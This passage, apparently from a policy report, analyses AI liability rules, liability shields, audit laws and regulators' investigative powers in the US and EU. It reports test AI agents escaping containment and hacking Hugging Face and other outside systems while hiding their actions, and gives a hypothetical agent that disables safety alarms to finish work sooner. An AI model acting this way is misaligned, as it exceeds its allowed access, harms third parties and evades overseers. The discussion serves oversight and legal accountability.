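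*The Case for AI Liability* (Weil 2025) responds to Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar who fears that liability rules that differ by state would stifle innovation and put small developers at a disadvantage. The institute's compute threshold largely addresses the concern about small developers.

Open models are the hardest case. Under the institute's bill, a developer that published a model's weights would be strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes caused by the model or anything derived from it for the next five years. The developer could not recall the copies, so its safest course would be never to publish. Supporters of the bill may welcome that result for the most dangerous models, but published weights let independent researchers study a model's safety, and they reduce the power of the few companies that keep theirs secret. Ramakrishnan thinks that publishing even a model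 that is good at hacking could sometimes help defenders more than attackers, especially once similar models are available from other countries.

Weil concedes that strong liability in one place may also drive developers to another. The institute's bill would partly protect a state that passed it, because it applies if a resident is harmed or if people in the state can use the model, wherever the developer is based. If California passed the bill, a developer that moved to Texas would still be subject to it unless the company also stopped serving Californians. Moving abroad could work better, since a court can't easily collect from a company with no assets in the country. Weil suggests treaties under which countries would enforce each other's judgments, but these would take years to negotiate.

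Abraham and Sharkey (2026) argue in *Untangling AI Liability* that negligence, product liability, strict liability and special statutes should each govern different uses of AI or different kinds of harm. Limiting strict liability to catastrophes would fit that approach and leave the chatbot suits under the rules courts already apply.

Strict liability could also reduce what the public learns from lawsuits. A claimant who has to prove carelessness must find out who ignored a warning and why, but one who only has to prove causation does not need the developer's internal emails. Ramakrishnan raises this concern but does not think it decisive, because claimants who want punitive damages will still look for evidence of bad conduct. Under Weil's proposal they would have to look for it, since the size of the award would depend on how dangerous the developer should have known its model was.

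## Liability shields in return for audits and safety reports

Some scholars and legislators have proposed liability shields, which would block or weaken some of the claims that injured people could bring against a developer. In return, the developer would accept audits, earn a certificate or publish safety reports. Strict liability, by contrast, would make developers pay for more of the harm their models cause.

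A developer that took reasonable care already has a good defense against a negligence claim. A shield makes a difference if a jury would wrongly find a careful developer liable, or if the developer was careless. Supporters of shields mostly talk about mistaken juries, while opponents mostly talk about careless developers.

### Dean Ball's private certifiers

The policy researcher Dean Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, worked out a detailed version of the exchange, which either Congress or a state could adopt. It would work like this:

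1. A legislature creates a commission that licenses private organisations to certify developers. Applicants must show technical and legal competence and independence from the industry.
2. Each organisation publishes its own standards for safety and security. Developers can choose between organisations or stay out of the system.
3. The organisation certifies a developer that meets its standards, and audits it once a year.
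4. Nobody can then sue the developer in tort over harm that results from other people's misuse of its models.
5. The developer loses this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the organisation withdraws its certificate.
6. The commission checks the organisations periodically and can revoke the licence of one that ignored violations. Every developer that the organisation had certified then loses its protection.

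The certificate would cover the company as a whole, because developers update individual models almost weekly.

Ball included the last step to stop developers from choosing the most lenient certifier. A developer could lose its own protection if a careless competitor used the same certifier and caused a disaster. But a commission might hesitate to revoke a certifier's licence, because there are only a handful of frontier developers and revoking one licence could expose much of the industry to lawsuits at once. Ball's outline also leaves open whether revocation would revive claims over the disaster that prompted it. If it didn't, the victims of that disaster would still get nothing from the developer.

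The shield would not have helped OpenAI against Hugging Face, because Ball limits it to misuse by others. He writes that few people would dispute OpenAI's liability if one of its models escaped from a test and began defrauding strangers online. It is less clear how the shield would apply to the chatbot suits. The widow suing over the Florida State University shooting would probably lose her claim against a certified developer, because the gunman was a user. OpenAI also says that Adam Raine misused ChatGPT. Unless the statute defined misuse carefully, developers could describe many injuries to their own users as misuse.

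### Ball's case against relying on lawsuits

Ball thinks lawsuits are an appropriate way to govern many uses of AI but a bad way to govern its development. He compares frontier models to electricity and telephones. Victims of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company, and he expects AI to become as basic to everything people do. But a phone line only carries the fraudster's words, whereas a model can write the words, pick the victims and make the calls. Ball acknowledges that many industries protected from such lawsuits are among the most heavily regulated in the country.

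He also worries that a developer could foresee almost any harm, because people use intelligence in everything they do. He imagines a world where people have the minds of apes and someone finds a spring whose water gives drinkers human intelligence. He asks whether she should be liable, if she sells the water, for everything that anyone later does with it. This is a good argument against unlimited liability, but a claimant in a negligence case also has to identify a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take.

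Ball's practical objections are stronger. Jurors with no expertise would write the first standards for frontier AI, in whichever cases reached them. Most suits end in dismissal or settlement, so companies would learn little about what the law requires. Claimants also tend to sue whoever has the most money. Ball's example is Manus, an agent that a Chinese startup built on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If a business's use of Manus hurt someone, Anthropic would be the easiest company to sue, however small its part in the harm.

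He adds that only about half of what defendants pay in tort cases reaches the victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal programme for vaccine injuries. That programme pays people who can no longer sue the manufacturer in the ordinary way, but Ball's proposal has no such fund. Someone injured by a criminal who used a certified developer's model could claim only from the criminal or another company involved.

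### Illinois SB 3444

An Illinois bill offered developers protection against much larger claims and required less in return. State senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444) in February 2026. Its shield applied only to "critical harm", meaning the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion of damage to property. The harm also had to result either from someone creating or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon with the model's help, or from the model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

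Under the bill, a developer would not have been liable for such a disaster if it had published and followed a safety and security protocol before releasing the model and published a transparency report at release. It would have lost this protection only if it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, so the bill would have excused ordinary carelessness. The wording was not limited to negligence claims, so the shield would apparently have blocked product liability and strict liability claims too.

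Nobody had to check whether the protocol was adequate, so a developer could have made it easy to follow by promising very little. The protocol needed only to summarize, at a high level, matters such as testing, risk thresholds and safeguards, and the developer chose the thresholds itself. The protocol also had to state whether outsiders would assess the risks, but it did not have to provide for an outside assessment.

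Some developers might have qualified without doing anything new. A company with a similar protocol could instead qualify by accepting the safety requirements of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already signed in 2025. It could also qualify by complying with a similar law in another state, which might have included California's SB 53.

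OpenAI supported the bill. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026) called this a notable shift for a company that had mostly defended itself against restrictive bills, and reported that critics considered the measure unusually permissive. The bill never got out of committee. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) shows that the senate extended the committee deadline several times, then sent the bill back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May. Within a week, Illinois legislators passed a different bill, SB 315, which requires outside audits from 2028 (MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*).

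### A gas leak under SB 3444 and under negligence

A hypothetical disaster shows what SB 3444 would have changed. Suppose a chemical plant uses an AI agent to manage maintenance. During testing, the developer saw the agent switch off alarms to finish jobs sooner, but considered the problem rare and released the agent without requiring a person to approve such changes. The developer had followed its published protocol, which did not mention alarms. One night the agent disables a gas alarm, and a leak kills 120 people in a nearby town and seriously injures 300.

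If a court values each death at $5 million and each serious injury at $1 million, the victims' losses come to $900 million. The table compares this leak with a smaller one that kills 60 people and seriously injures 30. It assumes the victims can prove carelessness and causation, and that the developer owes the full amount.

| What the victims recover from the developer | Larger leak (420 people) | Smaller leak (90 people) |
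|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | $900 million | $330 million |
| SB 3444, if the developer was careless | Nothing | $330 million |
| SB 3444, if the developer was reckless | $900 million | $330 million |

Under SB 3444, a careless developer would pay for the smaller leak but not for the larger one. If 95 people were killed or seriously injured, the developer would have a reason to argue that five more injuries were serious. Ball suggests a variation of his own proposal that would avoid this result. His shield could weaken or disappear above a certain size of harm, such as $500 million of property damage.

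The victims could still sue the plant's owner, because the bill protected only developers. If the owner had also been careless but could pay only $200 million, the victims would recover about 22 cents per dollar lost.

To recover more, the victims would have to prove that the developer was reckless, which usually means it knew of a serious risk and ignored it. The test results would be their best evidence, but a judge might dismiss the suit before the victims could demand them, especially if the published transparency report had left them out.

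### How California's SB 813 lost its shield

California spent about 18 months on a bill that began much like Ball's proposal. Its sponsor was Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow, and its author was Jerry McNerney, a Democratic state senator. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) describes the March 2025 version, under which private organisations chosen by the attorney general would have certified AI models and applications. Certification would have given immunity from civil claims for harm the AI caused. The law firm Pillsbury called this a "certification shield" and classified it as an affirmative defence, which a defendant has to raise and prove.

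By May 2025 McNerney had reduced the immunity to a rebuttable presumption, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813* (2025). A court would have presumed that a certified developer took reasonable care until the claimant proved otherwise. This was a much weaker shield than immunity, because claimants in negligence cases already have to prove carelessness. It might have mainly influenced jurors, because the judge would have told them that the law presumed the developer was careful.

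The bill no longer included the presumption by January 2026, when the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) listed its provisions. The California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents claimants' lawyers, opposed the bill at that stage. The industry group TechNet complained that the bill lacked "clear incentives". Without legal protection, developers no longer had an obvious reason to seek certification.

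Governor Newsom signed a much smaller law on 9 September 2026, and GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text. A state agency has until the start of 2028 to decide how auditors can qualify as independent verification organisations, which assess the risks of AI systems. Developers do not have to hire one. Failing to meet a standard identified under the law does not create liability by itself. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

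This sentence is all that remains of the shield, and it doesn't favour either side. In the gas leak case, the developer could use a clean audit as evidence of care, but an audit containing warnings about the alarms would help the victims. The audits are voluntary, so a developer that expected bad results could choose not to order one.

Newsom also signed a companion law on auditors, AB 1405, in September. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote it, planned to amend it to create a registry of independent AI auditors, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). In a June statement from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, she presented the two bills as a way to build a system of verified auditors and known standards. Neither she nor McNerney described the system as protection from lawsuits.

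### The FRONTIER Act shields the verifiers

Congress has considered making independent verification compulsory. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, put forward the *FRONTIER Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, after releasing an earlier draft with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Its strictest rules would apply to developers that had earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the previous three years. Each would have to hire a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department to assess its safeguards at least every six months.

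The bill contains no shield for developers. Someone injured by a model could still sue for negligence, and a favourable assessment would at most be evidence for the developer. That evidence might be weak, because the assessors must decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model that brings the public $50 billion of benefits and carries $1 billion of expected catastrophic harm could pass even if the developer had refused to spend $10 million on a filter that would halve the risk. Under the Hand formula, that refusal would be negligent, because the filter would prevent $500 million of expected harm.

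The verification organisations themselves would be shielded from almost all lawsuits if a catastrophic risk from a model they had assessed became a disaster. People who had lost only property could not sue them. Those suing over deaths or serious physical injuries would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and could not demand documents until the organisation had had a chance to seek dismissal and the judge had ruled on any such request.

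There is a reasonable argument for protecting these organisations, since a small firm would be foolish to assess frontier models if one mistake could expose it to billions of dollars of claims. Instead, the bill would require the Commerce Department to revoke a firm's licence if models it had verified turned out to be unacceptably risky, unless the firm had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. But revoking a licence does not compensate victims. The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from a federal law that protects makers of emergency medical products. That law comes with a compensation programme for injured people, which the FRONTIER Act lacks.

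### Preemption as a shield

Congress could also protect developers without giving them immunity. It could do so through preemption, the principle that federal law overrides conflicting state law, including tort law. In 2008 the Supreme Court rejected a suit over a balloon catheter that had burst inside a patient's artery. Federal regulators had approved the catheter, and Congress had barred states from adding requirements for approved medical devices. The court held that a duty under state tort law was such a requirement, so the patient lost claims he could have brought over most other products.

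The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause is narrower. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosing information about catastrophic risks, undergoing outside audits, and reporting incidents. They could still enforce general laws that do not target AI developers, which should preserve ordinary negligence and product liability claims. They could also keep laws that protect children from AI systems. The Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill does target developers, but its main provision determines who pays for harm, which is outside the three areas.

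If a jury found a developer careless for not hiring an outside auditor, the developer could still argue that the verdict imposed an audit requirement on it. The exception for general laws should defeat that argument, though developers would probably try it because it worked for the catheter maker. The word "new" is also ambiguous when applied to a law already in force, such as SB 53. If the Act displaced SB 53, claimants could no longer use a breach of it as evidence of carelessness, but they could use a breach of the federal rules instead.

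The wider dispute over state AI laws remains unsettled. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a ten-year ban on enforcing many of these laws. Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws cannot by itself abolish a state's tort law, so his task force has to persuade judges that the Constitution or an existing federal statute overrides the law it challenges. The FRONTIER Act will lapse if the current Congress does not pass it, and its supporters would have to reintroduce it in a House with a Democratic majority.

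If both had become law, it would also have ended the liability shield in SB 3444 without giving developers a federal replacement. The Illinois bill provided that its rules would stop applying once the federal government adopted overlapping requirements.

### Whether the exchange makes AI safer

The best argument for a shield is that it could persuade developers to spend money on safety before anyone gets hurt. Suppose a developer expects to pay $100 million in damages over the life of a model. A safety programme costing $50 million would reduce this only to $60 million, partly because juries might still find the company careless. The developer would skip the programme because it saves $40 million, less than it costs. If the programme also earned complete protection from these claims, it would save the full $100 million, and the developer would pay for it.

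By the same arithmetic, a weak shield could backfire. If the developer could earn the protection with a $1 million report, it would publish the report, skip the programme and save $99 million. The public would face the same risk as before, with less chance of compensation. SB 3444 was closer to this weak shield than to Ball's proposal, because it didn't require an outsider to check the developer's work.

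Ball's approach depends on good certifiers, and there may not be enough of them yet. In a letter opposing AB 1405, quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, four industry groups called the AI auditing system "virtually non-existent". The groups had an interest in discouraging audits, but they were right that the profession lacked agreed standards. The Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety*, which discusses the original bill, also urged caution about who gets to certify that companies are making a genuine effort. A poor audit does more damage when it brings a liability shield, because the certifier's mistake can then defeat victims' claims.

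Another problem is that developers may pay the organisations that assess them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies earned fees from the issuers of the securities they rated, and they gave top ratings to many that later failed. California's law lets a verification organisation accept payment from the company it assesses, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. An organisation that wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. Ball suggests making certifiers' staff sell their shares in AI companies and limiting how many of them can come from the industry, but neither measure would stop certifiers from competing for customers. A policy framework that Anthropic released in June proposes government or pooled funding for evaluators, which would do more to make them independent of any one developer.

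Taking away victims' claims is harder to justify. Congress also limited lawsuits against nuclear plant operators and vaccine makers, but it set up other ways to pay injured people. A legislature could similarly require certified developers to contribute to a fund for victims of misuse. This would make the shield less valuable to developers, but they would still avoid unpredictable verdicts, the benefit Ball emphasises.

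Legislatures may also no longer need to offer a liability shield to get audits. When Ball published his proposal in 2025, no state required frontier developers to hire outside auditors, so legal protection was one way to persuade them to do it. A year later, OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported Illinois's SB 315, which requires such audits, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it.

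## Written answers, records and incident reports that regulators can demand

Besides requiring audits, Illinois's SB 315 makes developers report serious incidents to the state without being asked, as earlier laws in California and New York do. Regulators can also demand documents and written answers from a particular company, though the public sees little of what they collect. Regulators don't need a hearing or a lawsuit to make these demands, so they can start asking questions long before a victim's case reaches discovery.

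### Standing duties in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and the other two laws take effect on 1 January 2027. All three place their main duties on companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and earned more than $500 million in the previous year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as a common model for state regulation, but they differ in some details.

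| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days; 24 hours if harm is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Who oversees reporting | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
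| Outside audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Its own whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |

None of the three laws appears to require an oath for incident reports, and victims can't sue under them over a missing report. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* says the New York law creates no private right to sue, and Latham & Watkins notes that only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois law. A victim could still use a breach as evidence of carelessness in a negligence suit.

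The penalties are small for companies of this size. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company covered. A developer that feared a large lawsuit might save money by staying silent, even if the omission were discovered and it had to pay the penalty.

### What counts as a reportable incident

SB 53 requires a report only for a "critical safety incident", which means one of the following:

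- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The Hugging Face intrusion may not qualify as a reportable incident. It injured nobody and fell far short of SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe, so it would have to qualify under the clause on deception. OpenAI could say that its agents exploited a software flaw and deceived nobody. California officials could reply that the agents hid what they were doing, but the officials would need the logs to prove it. The Illinois law closely follows the definitions in the other two laws, so it may have the same gap.

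Even when an incident is reportable, the three states' laws require the developer to tell state officials, not the victim. OpenAI had identified the breach of the Australian Medicare portal by 12 August but did not warn the government until 10 September. If a similar breach had been reportable in all three states, the deadlines for telling state officials would have been 15 August in New York and Illinois and 27 August in California.

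SB 53 also requires the largest developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. This duty fits the Hugging Face case better, because OpenAI was running an unreleased model internally. The summaries would give officials a chance to see the danger before an accident. But the California Legislature exempted both the summaries and the incident reports from the state's public records law, so Hugging Face could not get them through a records request. It could still ask OpenAI for copies in discovery.

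### False statements and whistleblowers

SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. The ban applies to blog posts as well as reports to the state, so it covers statements that could never be perjury. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. OpenAI's July claim that it had "discovered this anomalous activity internally" would be a difficult test case, because OpenAI could argue that the statement was about an ordinary intrusion and not a catastrophic risk. In New York, the attorney general can also sue a large developer for making false statements.

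Officials can't easily tell that a report is false, or that a company should have filed one, unless someone inside tells them. SB 53 therefore protects some employees from retaliation if they tell regulators or their employer about violations of the law or about dangers to public health or safety that arise from a catastrophic risk (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

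This protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A security responder at OpenAI who disagreed with letting the June test continue might have been covered. But the responder would have been protected for reporting a danger only with reasonable cause to think that the danger was substantial and stemmed from a catastrophic risk. A fear that the agents might break into one more company's servers would probably not have been enough. California's general whistleblower law might still have helped if the responder reasonably believed that OpenAI was breaking another law.

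The final RAISE Act dropped the whistleblower protection that earlier drafts included, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. New York's labour law already protects workers who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to the public, so the omission matters less than it may seem. Illinois will require confidential channels for employees' concerns, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Illinois Senate Democrats say the state will also set up a way for the public to report incidents, which could help when a victim notices an attack before the developer does.

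### Demands made case by case

The standing duties depend on the developer recognising and reporting an incident. Regulators can find out some of what developers leave out by asking questions. The table lists the main powers they have used or could use against frontier developers.

| Power | Who uses it | Are answers under oath? | Penalty for silence | Penalty for falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
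| Section 6(b) order | Federal Trade Commission | If the commission requires it | Daily fine; contempt if a court orders an answer | Fine or prison |
| Civil investigative demand | Federal Trade Commission | Yes, for written answers and testimony | Contempt if a court orders an answer | Fine or prison |
| State subpoena | State attorney general | Yes, for testimony | Usually contempt after a court order | Perjury charge if the answer was sworn |
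| AI Act request for information | European Commission | No | Fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | The same fine |

Knowingly and wilfully making a materially false statement to a US federal agency is a crime even if the statement is unsworn. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, the same as for perjury, which falls under a separate law. The main practical advantage of an oath is that a named person has to take responsibility for the answer.

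### Section 6(b) orders and the 2025 partnerships report

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces federal consumer protection law and, with the Justice Department, competition law. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it order companies to answer specific questions in writing, even if it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. It can therefore send the same questions to a whole industry and compare the answers.

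In January 2024 the FTC sent section 6(b) orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. It asked about multibillion-dollar investments by Microsoft in OpenAI and by Amazon and Google in Anthropic. The companies had 45 days to hand over their agreements and explain the strategic reasons for the deals, any oversight rights the investors had, and how the partners decided on new product releases.

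FTC staff published a report on the answers in January 2025. They found that the cloud companies had obtained large equity stakes in the developers. Some deals also gave the cloud companies rights to share revenue, to be consulted on certain decisions or to limit the developer's work with competitors. The developers had agreed to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services. Staff warned that such deals could make it harder for developers to change cloud providers and for rival companies to get computing power and skilled engineers. They described many of the terms only generally, because the FTC can't publish companies' confidential commercial information.

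The FTC obtained details of private contracts that outsiders could only have guessed at, but its report came a year after the orders. A study that slow would be little use for stopping a dangerous test. The orders dealt with competition, so the report contains no comparable findings about safety.

A safety study could be more useful now, because the problem extends beyond two companies. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google disclosed in September 2026 that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a security test. The FTC could order every frontier developer to list every time in the past year that a model under test reached an outside system, including when it happened, who first noticed and when the company told the victim. The answers would help regulators judge whether the companies that disclosed incidents had worse security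 than their competitors or had just searched their records more carefully. They would not include incidents that a company never detected.

### The FTC's 2026 inquiry

The FTC has so far used a power other than section 6(b) for the 2026 incidents. It confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) distinguishes this investigation from the earlier study of partnerships. The investigation could lead to a case against a company, whereas a section 6(b) study usually leads to a report.

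On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena it uses when it suspects unfair or deceptive practices. In demands of more than 50 pages each, it asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, which Curi (2026) first reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. A spokesperson said, without naming them, that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

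Executives answering an FTC demand testify to the agency's own investigators, under oath and in private. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* seems mistaken in suggesting that the FTC could make the companies testify before Congress. By 4 November the FTC had announced no testimony dates and no case against either company, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026).

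The inquiry also covers METR, one of the two outside groups to which OpenAI gave transcripts of its agents' actions (Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*). Investigators could compare METR's records with OpenAI's account to check whether OpenAI had left anything out. But outside groups may be less willing to help if they expect a federal demand every time they study an accident, and developers may be less willing to give them transcripts.

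Infobae reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, thinks the logs showed the systems following instructions and not acting on their own. He also suggested that developers should be liable when agents they instruct in security tests end up hacking someone, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. His view of the logs conflicts with OpenAI's description of "dangerous actions that no human directed", though both could be partly right. OpenAI told its agents to solve hacking problems but, by its account, did not tell them to attack Hugging Face. The exact instructions would show how close the assigned tasks were to the attack.

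The FTC may struggle to bring a consumer protection case over the Hugging Face incident. An unfair practice has to cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh. Hugging Face is a business, and it bore most of the known costs. The FTC could argue that future escapes are likely to hurt consumers, or that a developer deceived customers by overstating its safeguards. The demand for marketing materials would help with the second argument.

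Even if the FTC brings no case, it will have collected evidence that others may want. It generally has to keep that evidence confidential, but it can't withhold it from Congress for that reason. After control of Congress changes in January, a committee could therefore ask the FTC for the companies' documents instead of collecting them all itself.

Ferguson also co-chairs a federal task force that has told all AI companies to report safety incidents immediately, Infobae reports. That deadline is shorter than any set by the three states. It is unclear what law would allow the task force to punish a company that ignored the instruction.

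### State attorneys general

In early August, before the FTC confirmed its inquiry, 15 Republican state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the Hugging Face intrusion. Mack (2026) reported the letter on 3 August in *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*.

According to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, the coalition told OpenAI to preserve all relevant documents, data and communications, protect employees who reported wrongdoing, and stop the tests until it could run them safely.

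A letter like this is not a subpoena, and OpenAI would not break the law just by failing to answer it. Its main effect is to help preserve records. A company that expects a lawsuit has to keep relevant evidence, and a court can punish it for destroying any. After the letter, OpenAI could hardly claim that it had not expected a lawsuit. The letter is particularly useful for preserving agents' logs, which take up a lot of storage and which a company might otherwise delete routinely.

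Alabama, one of the 15 states, followed up with a subpoena on 24 August. *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), from the Alabama Attorney General's Office, says the state is investigating whether OpenAI violated Alabama's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and other consumer protection laws. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced his own subpoena on 1 October, according to Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*. Bonta also enforces SB 53, so he could compare OpenAI's documents with what the company had reported to the state.

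### The European Union's powers

On paper, the EU's AI Act gives regulators stronger powers than any of the American laws. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to request documents from developers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and impose fines, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains. A company with an annual turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

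The Commission may interview a company's staff, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), but written answers are not under oath. The rules are still stricter than perjury law in that the Commission can fine a company for an incomplete or misleading answer, even if the answer is literally true and the company was only careless. OpenAI could have faced a fine if it had repeated its July claim to the AI Office without giving the date.

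The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The other asked developers about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release.

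In October Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests after the AI Office found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relayed the report but had not verified it independently. The AI Office may also struggle to check the answers. It has about 125 staff, and it took months to get access to test Anthropic's Mythos model, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*

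### Whether Europe's reporting duty covers escaped tests

The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents without undue delay. This duty might not cover the Hugging Face intrusion, for two reasons.

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident by the harm it causes: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Hugging Face would have to argue that rebuilding its servers amounted to serious property harm. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, is broader because it also covers serious cybersecurity breaches.

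The other reason is that the Act generally exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. OpenAI never meant to release its research model, so it could argue that the exemption applied. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, say the current rules don't cover testing. The Commission disagrees. It told Soares that developers' duties last from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement, and its spokesman says the Commission can act if a loss of control during testing affects the EU's internal market.

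The Commission's reading makes more sense as policy, since a model that escapes from a test can do as much damage as one on the market. But the exemption is in the text of the Act, and a court may give it more weight than the Commission does.

The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their July incidents before announcing them. This is weak evidence that the reporting duty works, because the companies were about to make the incidents public anyway. Soares reports that OpenAI did not file a required report about a May incident in which its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages.

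### The White House accord

The accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026 relies on the companies to police themselves through internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. House Speaker Mike Johnson called its commitments "voluntary", and Trump said it was "morally" binding, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The accord gives regulators no new power to demand records and sets no penalty for companies that ignore it.

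The accord could still have some indirect legal effect. If a developer told customers that it was following the accord when it wasn't, the FTC could treat the statement as deceptive, as it has when companies broke their published privacy promises. But the FTC would have to prove that the developer had broken a specific promise, which would be difficult with general commitments to good internal controls.

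## How Congress can compel testimony

Congress can question executives in public even if it doesn't suspect them of breaking a law. But the majority party controls Congress's power to make them answer, and in 2026 most of the lawmakers who wanted to use that power on AI companies were in the minority.

### What the sponsors asked for

In a letter of 10 August, Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) told House Speaker Mike Johnson that the "CEOs of the largest AI companies should answer questions under oath." They also wanted independent experts to testify. The hearings would look for negligence and establish what caused the breaches and what regulation would prevent a repeat. The letter also raised the threat of mass unemployment, which executives could discuss at length instead of the breaches.

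Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, repeated the call in the week of the November elections. Democratic senator Ed Markey warned technology executives to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas we'll be printing", according to The Korea Times' *Silicon Valley faces Democratic reckoning after betting on Trump*. *Democrat immediately threatens subpoenas for tech executives in wake of midterms* (McGreevy, 2026) describes the threat as aimed at Big Tech in general, so some of Markey's subpoenas might not concern escaped agents.

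### Who can call a hearing or issue a subpoena

Committees and subcommittees hold the power to issue subpoenas, so neither Casar nor Markey can issue one on his own. In the House, they can issue one by majority vote, and most committees let the chair issue one alone. Senate committees set their own rules, and some require either a vote or the consent of the senior minority member.

Chairs also schedule hearings, which is why Casar's group asked Johnson to work with them. The Next Web's *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath* reports that Johnson met OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman in June, called the meeting productive and described a "light touch" approach to regulation.

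Minority members can still obtain a subpoena by proposing it in committee and winning over a few members of the majority. In July 2025 three Republicans on a House subcommittee joined Democrats in voting to subpoena the Justice Department's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Summer Lee, who proposed that subpoena, later signed Casar's letter.

A congressional inquiry has to concern something Congress could legislate about. The Supreme Court held in 1957 that Congress cannot expose people's affairs merely for the sake of exposure. An inquiry into AI accidents would easily meet this test. OpenAI asked Congress in September for mandatory national safety rules, so it could hardly argue that its safety record is irrelevant to legislation. Courts rarely block a congressional subpoena in advance, so a company that thinks one is improper usually has to refuse to comply and defend itself later.

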